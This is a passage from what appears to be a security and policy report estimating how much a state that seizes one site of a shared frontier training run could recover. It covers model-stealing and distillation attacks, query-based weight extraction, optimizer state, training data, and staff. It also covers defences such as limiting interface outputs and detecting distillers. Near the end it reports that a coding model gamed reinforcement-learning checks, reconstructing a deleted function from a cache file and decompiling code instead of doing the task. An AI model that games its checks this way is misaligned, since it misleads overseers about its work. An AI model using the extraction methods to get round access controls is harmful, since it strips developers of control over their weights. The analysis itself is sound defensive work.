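The fifth model, Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion weights), showed the same pattern. On Llama 2 70B, hiding the last two of 80 layers let the copy reach 74.9%, while hiding the first two limited it to 21.7%.

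The copy that scored 22% was guessing. It got about 50% on a test with two choices per question, 23% on one with four, and practically zero on maths, programming and questions that needed a written answer. Its score therefore doesn't mean that it kept a fifth of the original's ability. More queries helped only where the attack already worked. With 500,000 queries instead of 51,000, the copy of Llama 2 7B without its last layer rose from 86.5% to 96.9%, but the one without its first layer rose only from 25.3% to 25.8%.

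The boundary between easy and hard layers depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, a copy that lacked only the 17th scored 37%, one that lacked only the 25th scored 69%, and one that lacked only the 31st scored 86%. These scores use a slightly different average, on which a copy with no known layers scored 31%. In Mistral 7B, the change came later, at around layer 24. In the two Phi models, only the first pair of layers gave strong protection, and in a much smaller model, OPT-350M, the middle layers protected best.

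### The theorem behind the pattern

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about why early layers should protect better. It describes an infinitely deep model whose layers contain attention but no feed-forward part. In each layer, whatever the tokens' lists of numbers have in common doubles, while the differences between tokens grow by a factor of at most 1 + β, where β is less than 1. Suppose that the attacker replaces one layer, located at a fraction α of the model's depth. The differences between tokens then vanish from the final output, relative to its size, whenever

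α < log₂(2 / (1 + β))

With β = 0.5, this covers the first 41% of the layers. A model whose output is the same for every token is useless.

The theorem is weak support for the experiments, and the measurements are much better evidence. Real models have a limited number of layers, and feed-forward parts contain most of their weights. The theorem also applies to any replacement whose weights come from a continuous random distribution, however close they are to the originals. The same growth rates imply that even the intact model would lose the differences for almost every input, so the theorem can't explain why the original works and the copy doesn't.

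### How much carries over to a seized site

The attacker in these tests can see the locked block's output, which a public interface doesn't show, but this made little difference. Only SEM uses that output, and on Llama 2 70B all three methods gave copies between 77% and 79% without the last layer, and between 21% and 23% without the first two. SEM's failure on the first two layers suggests that a state training replacement layers on recorded traffic may also fail if it has as little data, since even direct targets were not enough.

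A bigger difference is that the state lacks 90 of 120 layers. Two of the tests come close to this. In the third row of the table, the attacker knew only the first six layers, much like the host of site 1, although that test also added noise to the model's answers. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, the attacker knew the last 16 of 32 layers, a larger share than the host of site 4 would have. In both cases, the copy did no better than one made without knowing any layers.

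These tests used very few queries, however. At no more than 512 tokens each, 51,000 examples contain at most 26 million tokens, about 1/77,000 of the 2 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Even 500,000 examples would contain at most 256 million. FT-all and FT-closed also changed the weights in very small steps, which suit fine-tuning a trained model better than training new layers from random numbers. The results show that a modest number of queries can't fill a large gap, but not that captured layers would remain useless to a government with billions of tokens of answers and 10,000 accelerators. In Blagoev and colleagues' tests, which used ordinary text and no teacher, a small model recovered from the loss of a middle stage with about 2.5% of a full run's training.

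The pattern could matter if three hosts combined their shards. If they lacked only the last stage, they might be able to train a replacement fairly easily on the finished model's answers, but a missing first stage would be harder to replace. A project worried about such a coalition should therefore give the first stage to the host it trusts most. This conflicts with the earlier advice to give the first stage to the least trusted host, which was meant for a single host that might record traffic. The project would have to decide which threat was more likely with little evidence about either, because Huang and colleagues hid only one or two of the last layers, whereas the last stage of the example run has 30.

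### When the captured layers are out of date

Huang and colleagues' attacker knows layers from the finished model. A state that seizes its site halfway through the run has older versions of its layers, because the partners keep changing those layers, first in the rest of the run and then in the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The age of the captured weights would harm SEM most at sites 2 to 4, because the replacement would learn to produce activations for the finished model's later layers, while the state's copies of those layers were trained on activations from an earlier version. FT-closed leaves the captured layers unchanged, so the new layers have to make up for whatever the captured ones never learned. FT-all would be affected least, because it updates the captured layers along with everything else.

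Huang and colleagues did not test outdated layers. The loss from using them is probably small for layers captured in the last days of the run, when the weights change slowly, and larger for layers from the first week. Fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than the main run does, so layers captured at the end of the main run should still closely match those of the deployed model.

Queries help a state far more if it has a complete but slightly outdated model. If every site trained a full copy with DiLoCo and the partners did the final fine-tuning elsewhere, the seized copy would lack only that last phase, for which the finished model's answers would be good training data. The state would be in much the same position as the six accused companies, which used such answers to improve their own models. It could train on 10 billion tokens in less than two hours.

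For a state with one pipeline stage, a reasonable guess for the excludability ratio is 0.5 to 0.8, or 52 to 83 days on one site. The upper end is the same as without queries, because training on the finished model's answers may add only skills that depend on a well-trained base model. The lower end applies if the answers save another tenth of the original computing. On the same assumptions, a state with queries but no captured layers would have a ratio of 0.7 to 0.8, so the captured layers would save at most 21 days. A state that wanted only a few skills, such as programming, could distil them into a smaller model in much less time, but that model would not be equivalent to the finished one.

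### Calculating the weights from queries

Distillation copies a model's behavior, but cryptanalysts have the more ambitious aim of calculating its weights from chosen inputs and the resulting outputs. If this worked on a whole model, a state could obtain the missing layers without training them.

Querying a finished model has so far recovered only one small part of commercial models. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues recovered the width and embedding matrices of production language models, as Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues note in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026). The attack exploits the last step, where the model multiplies its final list of numbers by the output table to get a score for every token. In the example model, that step turns 16,384 numbers into 128,000 scores, so the scores can vary in only 16,384 independent ways. Collecting enough sets of scores therefore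 reveals the width and the output table, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

The output table has 2.1 billion weights, about 0.5% of the example model. The host of site 4 already has it. Any other host would still have to learn a conversion table of 16,384 × 16,384 numbers before it could connect the output table to its captured layers.

Bhattamishra and colleagues show how to calculate the weights of a single attention head by querying it. One-token inputs show how the head turns a token into an output. Two-token inputs show how it divides its attention between the tokens, and each of these measurements gives one linear equation for the unknown weights. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the width, or more slowly if the head has a simpler internal structure, as heads in large models usually do. They also prove that queries can't in general determine the weights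 of several heads working together, because different weights can give identical outputs. This is a smaller obstacle for a state than for a cryptanalyst, since the state only needs a model that behaves the same way.

By December 2026 researchers had moved on to recovering complete layers. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered a layer of about a million weights, using roughly one query for every two to four weights. At the 16-bit precision common in real models, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than 1%.

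Zheng and colleagues' attack runs under conditions far from those of a public interface. The attacker knows the layer's design, can feed it any list of numbers within a size limit, and reads its complete output. The layer also lacks the positional encoding that tells a model the order of its tokens. A layer of the example model has 3.3 billion weights, about 3,000 times as many as the layer they attacked, and would need some 870 million queries even at the lowest rate they measured. They also mention a method from November 2026 that handles several layers at once, but it was tested only on small synthetic models, with much higher numerical precision than real models use.

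*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) describes an attack on trained image models instead of synthetic ones, again with direct access to a single part. The attack used 8,193 queries to recover most of the directions in the first table of weights of one feed-forward part, then fitted the rest. When the reconstructed part replaced the original, the image model's classifications matched those of the original model more than 92% of the time. The attack uses 2d² + 1 queries, where d is the width, which was 64 for these models. At the example model's width, that would be 537 million queries.

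None of these methods would work through a public interface, which accepts tokens and returns tokens only after all 120 layers have acted on them. An attack would be easier if the partners ran the finished model split across several countries, because the two hosts on either side of a stage could choose its inputs and read its outputs. However, that stage would contain 30 layers rather than one.

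### Whether known layers make the rest easier

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from small fully connected networks. Its method works upward from the first layer. Calculating a neuron's weights requires the values that the layers below pass to it, so any error in those layers carries over into the result. If the true lower layers are known, each suitable input also gives extra equations, which can determine weights that would otherwise remain ambiguous.

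Knowing the early layers therefore helps in principle, which would favour the host of site 1, because it can calculate exactly what layer 31 receives for any text. But this may not be enough. Biswas and colleagues gave their method the true lower layers as well as gradients and hidden activations. In the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network, the method still recovered no neurons with ReLU, a common activation function. With a variant called Leaky ReLU, it recovered 51 to 57.

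Unlike the researchers in these tests, the host of site 1 also couldn't give layer 31 an arbitrary list of numbers, because the finished model accepts only text, and it would see the effect only after 90 unknown layers. For now, direct recovery therefore hardly changes the excludability ratio. That could change, since researchers went from recovering single heads to recovering a complete layer within a year, and Zheng and colleagues disclose that AI contributed substantially to their paper.

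### How the partners can respond

Cutting off access stops distillation completely only if the partners restrict the model to a small group of trusted users. If they sell it to the public, the state can reach it through intermediaries. The US agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known as transfer stations, that get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. They say the accused companies also used cloud providers and aggregators, and switched automatically to another route when a developer blocked one. A government could do the same through friendly states or companies abroad. A member state could also collect answers before the seizure, while its access was still legitimate.

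Limiting what the interface returns takes little effort and is worth doing. Returning only text, without token probabilities, protects the output table and removes the richest training signal. The partners could also hide the model's written reasoning and show only its conclusions, since the agencies list extracting reasoning among the more advanced distillation tactics. Rounding numerical outputs or adding noise is less reliable. Hasan and Vassilev found that both greatly reduced recovery at first, but adjusting the attack's measurements restored most of it.

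NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that developers watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company. They also want developers, cloud companies and aggregators to share information, because a campaign spread over several providers may look harmless to each. Detection works best against a state that needs a lot of data. On a popular service, 51,000 queries would hardly stand out, but collecting 10 billion tokens would require either a few accounts with conspicuously heavy use or a great many with ordinary use.

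The agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. But honest customers who came under suspicion would also get worse answers. The accused companies already check the quality of the data they collect to spot such countermeasures.

The partners could also change the finished model so that the captured layers no longer fit it. Long and colleagues' transformations would do this with little overhead and make it harder for the state to combine its shard with any it steals later. They would not hinder distillation, because the state's old layers only have to work with new layers that it trains itself, and changing the model's internal coordinates does not change its answers.

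To counter a state that relies on queries, the partners would have to keep improving the model so that the captured layers fell further behind. Most developers do this anyway, but each improved version that the partners release also gives the state better answers to learn from.

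## Optimizer state, training data, code and staff

The earlier estimates in days assume that the host state has suitable training text, working code and people who can use both. A seized site supplies some of these in full and others hardly at all. It also supplies the optimizer state, which is several times larger than the model but saves very little training.

### What the optimizer stores

Most large runs use an optimizer called Adam, usually in a variant called AdamW. At each step it takes the gradient g of every weight w and computes

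m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η [ m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw ]

Here m is the running average of the gradients and v is the running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ pulls every weight slightly towards zero.

The first average, m, gives the direction of the step, and the second, v, gives its scale. If a weight's gradient is 0.001 at every step, m and √v are both 0.001, and the weight moves by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, √v is still 0.001 but m is close to zero, so the weight hardly moves. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*, randomly skipped updates to one average or the other when training a 60-million-weight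 model. Skipping updates to v gradually worsened the final loss, while skipping updates to m destabilised training much more.

The optimizer also keeps a 4-byte copy of each weight. The machines calculate with 2-byte weights, and in the usual 2-byte format neighbouring values are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a change of 0.1% would disappear in rounding. The 4-byte copy lets many small changes add up. The copy and the two averages, at 4 bytes each, take 12 bytes per weight, or 4.8 TB in the example run.

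Some runs store less per weight. Blagoev and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model and its optimizer state take up roughly 700 GB, or 10 bytes per weight. The Muon optimizer keeps only one average, as *Memory-Efficient Subspace Optimization with Residual Correction* (2026) explains. Using it would reduce the example run's state to 8 bytes per weight, or 3.2 TB. Muon averages the gradients for a whole table of weights, then adjusts the result so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. Developers often keep AdamW for the embedding table and the normalisation weights, as *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) does for its Portuguese models, but this would add less than 1% to the total.

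In all these cases, the saved files normally include the weights. A project that guarded its model files but treated optimizer files as harmless technical data would leave the weights exposed.

### Resuming without the averages

A host that captured only the 2-byte weights could pad them with zeros to make 4-byte copies, with a rounding error of at most 0.4% per weight. It would then have to start both of the optimizer's averages from zero. At the first step, m̂ equals the gradient g and √v̂ equals the size of g, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, however small or noisy its gradient is. Engineers handle this by starting with a low learning rate and raising it over several hundred steps.

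The old averages would soon have faded anyway. At the common settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the old value of v has a weight of only 0.6% after 100 steps, and the old value of m has far less. One example site working alone would take 16 minutes to run 100 steps.

Experiments confirm that losing the optimizer state does little harm. Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, continued training a 15-billion-weight model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and found a negligible difference in accuracy between keeping the optimizer state and resetting it. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same for a model of 405 million weights after 40 billion more tokens. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, got a better result after clearing the optimizer's averages, with a perplexity of 23.27 against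 23.92, but that run also restarted its learning-rate schedule, which may explain the difference.

A more drastic restart gives a rough upper limit on the effect of losing the averages. Marin, an open project that publishes its training records, redesigned the attention layers of a 32-billion-weight model partway through training and continued from the saved weights. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, which one example site could process in an hour and 40 minutes. If a 400-billion-weight model behaves similarly, losing the averages would add less than 0.001 to the excludability ratio.

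The partners could make a captured model harder to train without changing its answers. Kim multiplied some tables of weights by a constant and divided their paired tables by the same constant, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. After further training with fresh averages, an altered model of 124 million weights reached a perplexity of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for an unaltered copy. But rebalancing the paired tables removed almost all of the penalty, so the change would delay only a host that didn't know about it.

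A host that holds only layers 1 to 30 can't compute the averages for layers 31 to 120. A weight's gradient depends on the signal entering its layer and the error coming back from later layers, and the host can't compute that error without the missing weights. The host loses nothing, because the averages are useful only for adjusting the missing weights. Once it has built replacement layers, their gradients will produce new averages within minutes. Blagoev and colleagues' method for rebuilding a lost stage also needs no optimizer state.

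### Full corpus, fixed shard or moving window

The example run's 15 trillion tokens take up about 60 TB at 4 bytes each, which fits on two or three large disks. A project could store the whole corpus at every site, give each site a fixed quarter, or send each site one portion at a time and delete each portion after use.

Palanciyan and colleagues chose the first option for their run on three supercomputers. All three machines stored the same corpus, and a coordinator on a separate server told them which parts to train on:

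1. The coordinator divides the corpus into blocks of about 2 million tokens, in a shuffled order that any site can recompute from a shared number, the seed.
2. Each site leases enough blocks for one round of local training, and the lease expires unless the site keeps reporting that it is active.
3. After training, the site saves a checkpoint and then marks its blocks as finished.
4. If a site falls silent, its unfinished blocks go back into the pool, and other sites can lease them.

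Over almost 24 hours, the American machine finished 1,181 blocks, the Finnish one 649 and the Dutch one 215. Sites dropped out four times, but only 25 of the 2,070 leased blocks had to go back to the pool, and no block was lost or used twice.

If a government seized one site, this design would limit the partners' loss to the work on a single lease, but it would not protect the data, since the government would have the whole corpus and the seed. A pipeline project that copied the design would also have to give its middle sites the text and its order, because they need both to turn recorded activations into training examples.

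Limiting a site to a fixed shard of the corpus may add little protection, since a quarter of the corpus could be nearly as useful to the host as all of it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as training on new text throughout. They tested models of up to 9 billion weights. If this holds for larger models, a host with 3.75 trillion tokens could repeat them four times and lose little.

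That works only if the shard is a fair sample. Palanciyan and colleagues shuffled their blocks because the corpus was not in random order, and sites given consecutive blocks would have received different topics. If each country kept its own national data at home, its shard might contain mostly one language and few scientific papers or computer programs. The host would then have to find the missing material elsewhere.

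A host that seizes a site will find the least training text if the site stores only a moving window of it and deletes each window after use. If each site trains a full copy of the model with 500 steps between merges, it needs only 2 billion tokens, or 8 GB, per round. But a host with covert access could save each window before the site deleted it. The text arrives slowly enough to record, at only 0.2 gigabits a second even at the first stage of a pipeline, where all of it passes through.

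| Arrangement | Text found in a sudden seizure | Text held by a host that copied it throughout the run |
|---|---|---|
| Full corpus at every site | 60 TB | 60 TB |
| Fixed quarter at each site | 15 TB | 15 TB |
| 500-step window, full model at each site | 8 GB | 15 TB |
| 500-step window, first or last stage of a pipeline | 32 GB | 60 TB |

### Which data is hard to replace

Most raw text comes from the public web. Web pages supplied about 86% of the tokens in the collection that Parmar and colleagues describe. Marin took 97% of its main training mix from Nemotron-CC, a public collection that Nvidia built from web pages. A government could download such collections before a seizure, so capturing the raw text would mainly save it the time needed to prepare the files.

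The choice of text is worth more. Parmar and colleagues' model scored an average of 48.9% on four tests. Training it on another 300 billion tokens of the original mixture raised the average to 51.5%. The same amount of training on a better mixture, with question-and-answer examples added for the last 50 billion tokens, raised it to 55.4% instead, a gain two and a half times as large. The question-and-answer set contained only 2.8 billion tokens, about 11 GB.

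Small, valuable datasets like this one are also the easiest to withhold. Parmar and colleagues got better results by adding the questions near the end than by using them throughout, so the partners could send such data to the sites in the last few days of training without making the model worse. A host that seized its site in the second week would find the early mixture but not the later one.

Synthetic text, which another model has written, is harder to classify. It made up about 30% of Marin's main mix, and that text is public. A host could also generate its own with an open model, or collect answers from the finished model. The partners' synthetic data may be much better, but a host with the corpus and the weights would need that data mainly to train later models.

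Reinforcement-learning tasks are probably the hardest to replace. Each one needs a problem, often a software environment for the model to work in, and a reliable way to check the result. Specialists may have spent months building and correcting a collection. However, the main training run doesn't use these tasks, so there is no reason to store them at a site used only for that run.

### Code, settings and logs

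A site can't train without the code, so a state that seizes the site will find a working copy. The code and its configuration files specify the architecture, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the division of work between machines. They also include any unpublished method that the run uses at that site. The state could get much of the remaining code from public sources. Palanciyan and colleagues, for example, built their system on two open-source programs and released their own code.

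Long and colleagues argue that a shared project can publish its code and data, as long as no participant ever holds the full weights. But a host with 10,000 accelerators, unlike a private participant, can repeat the run. If the code and data were public, it would need little more than 104 days of computing on those machines.

A single training setting can greatly affect a model's performance. When Palanciyan and colleagues raised the peak learning rate of their single-cluster run, its perplexity fell from 28.2 to 24.5 on the same amount of text. Their model was small and the first setting may have been poor, but a team that didn't have a good learning rate would have to find one by experiment.

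Logs of failed experiments show which approaches to avoid. In Marin's record of its 32-billion-weight model, for example, the team started with settings that had worked well for its 8-billion-weight model, but the loss began to jump sharply. The team limited the size of gradients and updates, skipped suspicious steps, rebuilt part of the optimizer state and tried Muon, but none of these stopped the jumps permanently. The jumps stopped only after the team added a step that rescales certain numbers inside attention, which other developers had already recommended.

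The team then accidentally included questions from a maths test in the training text and used a weak shuffling method that put related passages close together. It discarded the final phase of training, 1.07 trillion tokens, and repeated it with a better shuffle and different maths data. The score on the school maths test GSM8K rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The discarded phase was about a sixth as long as the whole successful run, so a host that made an equivalent mistake would lose 17 days on one example site. Marin has published all this, so a host can learn from it without seizing a site.

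A commercial or government project would have much larger private records. Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* that the final training runs of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The partners would probably keep most experiment records with the central research team. The site would have its own logs of loss, speed and equipment faults, which help with restarting the run but don't record the researchers' reasons for choosing the run's design.

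The best available way to convert know-how as a whole into computing is to use the rate at which training methods improve. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (*Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a team whose methods were a year out of date would need about 2.8 times as much computing, or 290 days on one site instead of 104. The excludability ratio would then be 2.8, because the original run used better methods.

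That figure is pessimistic for the host because many improvements soon become public. One is Muon, which reaches the same loss as AdamW in roughly half as many steps, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The code at the seized site would also contain the methods used in the main run. The host would lag mainly in work done elsewhere, such as data selection and later training.

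### Skill that nobody writes down

Even complete records may leave out part of what experts know, as MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers from the US weapons laboratories, who said they relied on judgement as well as calculation. Computer models of a bomb were only approximate, and learning when to trust them took years of work with experienced colleagues.

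MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes and found that the Soviet Union and Britain both took longer than the United States had. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on the original project. If written information were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of the skill could be lost, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it.

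Those delays may have had other causes, since both countries had to build an industry to produce plutonium and had been severely weakened by war. An American experiment also provides contrary evidence. In 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secret documents to design a bomb. By 1967, they had a credible design, although they never had to build it.

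Training an AI model probably depends less on tacit skill than building a bomb does. A copied program runs exactly as the original did, whereas a copied machined part always differs slightly. A failed trial wastes some machine time, and engineers can see within hours whether the loss is falling. Open-source software also lets people use a great deal of others' skill without fully understanding it.

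Large training runs depend on staff judgement. When Marin's training loss began to jump, some outside specialists said the run was doomed, some were unsure, and others thought the curve looked acceptable. The team tried one fix because another researcher had personally suggested it. Earlier success with a smaller model had also made the team overconfident. The host state's engineers would face similar decisions, perhaps without colleagues abroad to ask.

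### What the site's staff know

The staff at a seized site mainly know how to run its power, cooling, network and storage, and which faults are urgent. This knowledge is specific to the building and hard to get elsewhere. Palanciyan and colleagues had to adapt to different chips, software and network rules at each of their three sites. When they divided work badly between two machines, the faster one sat idle for 75% of each round, which fell to 8% after they adjusted the shares.

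The central research team knows why the model is designed as it is, what the data contains and what went wrong in earlier runs. Site staff can replace equipment or restart a job without this knowledge. A host that wants to repeat the existing run needs the site staff most, but to improve the model or train its successor it needs researchers, who may all work abroad.

A host government can offer staff who are its own citizens higher pay, restrict their travel or, under some countries' emergency laws, order them to work. If it leaves the operator in place, as the Netherlands did with Nexperia, many of them may stay in their jobs. Foreign engineers can leave unless the host detains them, which would widen the dispute with their governments.

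Forced work can produce results. In October 1946, Soviet authorities moved more than 2,000 German specialists to the Soviet Union, and some of them helped launch V-2 rockets there the following year. But unwilling staff may work slowly or hide problems. This would be hard to detect in the example run, which would stop about every 75 minutes even if everyone did their best.

The partners could reduce the risk by rotating staff between countries and giving each team only the information it needs. But ordinary faults would then take longer to fix, because fewer people would understand each site well.

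### AI systems in place of missing experts

A government short of specialists would probably turn to publicly available AI models, which can explain unfamiliar code, write scripts and suggest causes for a fault. Supplying a research idea that the host lacks is harder, and the models may not be able to do it.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the models it tested failed to reinvent a recent training method. On that evidence, a host without researchers can't count on AI systems to do their work.

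The host's engineers, with help from an AI system, would only have to understand and run the code for methods that the site already uses. They would have to reinvent the methods that the partners had kept elsewhere. Newer AI models may also learn a method from their training text once the method becomes public.

The partners' governments could try to cut the host off from commercial models, but they couldn't withdraw open models it had already downloaded. The host could run these on a small part of the seized site and continue the training on the remaining accelerators.

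## From an unfinished model to a usable frontier system

Suppose the state obtains a complete, readable checkpoint saved after 7.5 of the 15 trillion training tokens, the best it could get from a half-finished run. It might find one at a site that trains a full copy of the model or in an unencrypted backup store. The model can continue a piece of text, but it can't yet follow instructions reliably or work through long problems.

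The state still has to finish pretraining (the main run on general text), lower the learning rate, and train on selected data. It then has to teach the model to follow instructions, improve it with reinforcement learning, test it, and run it for users. The excludability ratios so far mostly stop at the end of the main run, so they leave out much of this work.

### What half of the tokens buys

The second half of pretraining takes as much calculation as the first:

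6 × (4 × 10^11 weights) × (7.5 × 10^12 tokens) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations

One site delivers 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so it needs about 52 days. Estimates of this kind come close to the computing time actually used. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used similar formulas to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours for DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported 2.8 million.

Half of the tokens bring much more than half of the improvement, because loss falls more and more slowly. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted this curve to several hundred training runs, in a study known as Chinchilla:

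L = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that no amount of training removes. Each doubling of D divides the last term by 1.21, so every doubling costs twice as much as the one before and gains less. For the example run, the formula gives:

| Share of the run completed | Tokens | Predicted loss | Share of the fall since the 1% point |
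|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 trillion | 2.04 | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5 trillion | 1.90 | 66% |
| 25% | 3.75 trillion | 1.86 | 82% |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 1.84 | 92% |
| 100% | 15 trillion | 1.82 | 100% |

The exact values depend on the text and the tokens, and the example run is far larger than anything in the study, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than the numbers. A recent run of almost the same length shows the same flattening. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion weights on 15.1 trillion tokens. Over the last 6.4 trillion tokens, the loss fell only from 1.01 to 0.98.

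The Chinchilla study also led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per weight, or 8 trillion for the example model. The captured checkpoint has therefore been trained on nearly that many. Developers often go well beyond the rule because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so even a difference of 0.02 may matter. Loss averages over every token, and most tokens are either easy to predict or impossible to predict exactly. A rare fact, or the one decisive step in a proof, hardly affects the average. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares a 7-billion-weight model with its predecessor. The new model needed 35% fewer tokens to reach the same loss, but 49% fewer to reach the same score on the knowledge test MMLU.

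Later training can also greatly improve a model without further pretraining. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training alone. Pretraining loss still matters, though. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering it improved reinforcement learning results for a coding model from the software company Cursor.

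### Why the checkpoint looks worse than it is

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually scores below its potential because the learning rate is still high. Each batch of text gives only a noisy estimate of the best direction, and large steps carry that noise into the weights. A single weight w shows the effect. Let its best value be 0 and its loss w²/2, and let each step be

w ← w − η(w + noise)

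If the noise has a variance of 1, w keeps jumping around 0, which adds η / (4 − 2η) to the average loss. The extra loss is 0.026 with η = 0.1 and 0.0025 with η = 0.01. Lowering the learning rate tenfold removes about nine tenths of the extra loss, even though w was already centered on its best value.

Many developers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which raises the learning rate quickly, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that the decay phase typically takes about 20% of the run and that perplexity drops dramatically during it. It also notes that training can resume from any point in the constant phase without loss of quality. This flexibility would help a state that captured a checkpoint as much as it helps developers extend a run.

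*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reproduces the sudden drop with a simple mathematical theory. In its simulations, lowering the learning rate over the whole run works best if the developer can choose the peak rate freely, but a shorter decay can be better if the peak is fixed. The state can't change the peak rate the partners used in the first half, so a short decay may suit it.

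Under several current schedules, a halfway checkpoint would come from the constant phase:

- *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes holding the peak for the first 28 of 45 trillion tokens.
- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes runs of 32 and 33 trillion tokens that lowered the learning rate only near the end.
- The K2 Team held the peak throughout pretraining and left the decay to the next stage.

Not every developer does this. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) lowered the learning rate of their 32-billion-weight model along a cosine curve, which falls to about 55% of its peak by the halfway point. A checkpoint from such a run looks better at first, but the state has less to gain from a decay phase.

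The second phase of the K2-Horizon run began in almost the same position as the host state would. After 7.05 trillion tokens, the team kept only the weights, discarded the optimizer state, changed the mix of text and raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps. Those steps used about 34 billion tokens, which one example site could process in six hours. The run continued for another 8 trillion tokens, although the team had to go back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times over the two phases, mostly after sudden jumps in the loss.

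When pretraining ended, the team averaged four checkpoints saved about 50 billion tokens apart. Averaging cancels some of the random movement in the weights and needs almost no computing. A state with a single checkpoint could make the other three in about 25 hours. The team then trained on another 1.1 trillion tokens of selected text, during which the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak and the loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65. That drop in loss is five times as large as the drop over the last 6.4 trillion tokens of pretraining, but the model was also adapting to new text, so the lower learning rate can't be assumed to account for all of it.

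A state in a hurry could start lowering the learning rate immediately. If the decay makes up 20% of the shortened run, it takes 1.9 trillion tokens, or 13 days on one site. The result should resemble a model trained on 9.4 trillion tokens from the start, with a predicted loss of 1.832. The remaining 39 days of the full run would lower this only to 1.820. The state would have a model to build on within two weeks, though not one equivalent to the full run's.

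### From text predictor to working assistant

Developers usually combine the decay with **mid-training**, a stage that uses carefully selected mathematics, code, long documents and examples of reasoning. The amount of text varies widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 150 billion tokens of mid-training after 5.9 trillion of pretraining for Olmo's 7-billion-weight model, and 3.2 trillion after 8 trillion for the small open model SmolLM3. The K2 Team used 1.9 trillion, which would take one example site 13 days to process. The state could use this text for the decay phase described above, so the times for the two stages shouldn't be added together.

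**Instruction tuning** trains the model on sample conversations with good answers. The K2 Team used about 330 billion tokens for its largest model, which would take one example site a little over two days to process. Finding suitable settings can multiply the computation needed. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and then spent about 12 hours testing and merging the results.

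In **reinforcement learning**, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or finding an answer with a search engine. A checking program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five versions in parallel, specialising in search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions, then merged their weights in a few minutes. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and instruction tuning took 8.6 days.

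The state may have the machines for all this but probably lacks the tasks, though answers from the finished model could help make up for this.

Developers have to test the model at every stage, partly because reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes the check. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a task in which the model had to rewrite a deleted function and worked out the function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another task, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these tricks with automated monitoring tools. A state that skipped testing might save a quarter of the time, based on the timings Ettinger and colleagues give for instruction tuning. But it might then deploy a model that had learned to pass its checks without doing the work, or one that exposed confidential data when acting as an agent.

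### How much computing later training takes

Two years ago, post-training added little to the cost of a model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.66 million GPU-hours for pretraining and only 5,000 for post-training, or 0.2% as many. The reinforcement learning that turned V3's base model into DeepSeek-R1 cost about $294,000, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which is about 5% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3.

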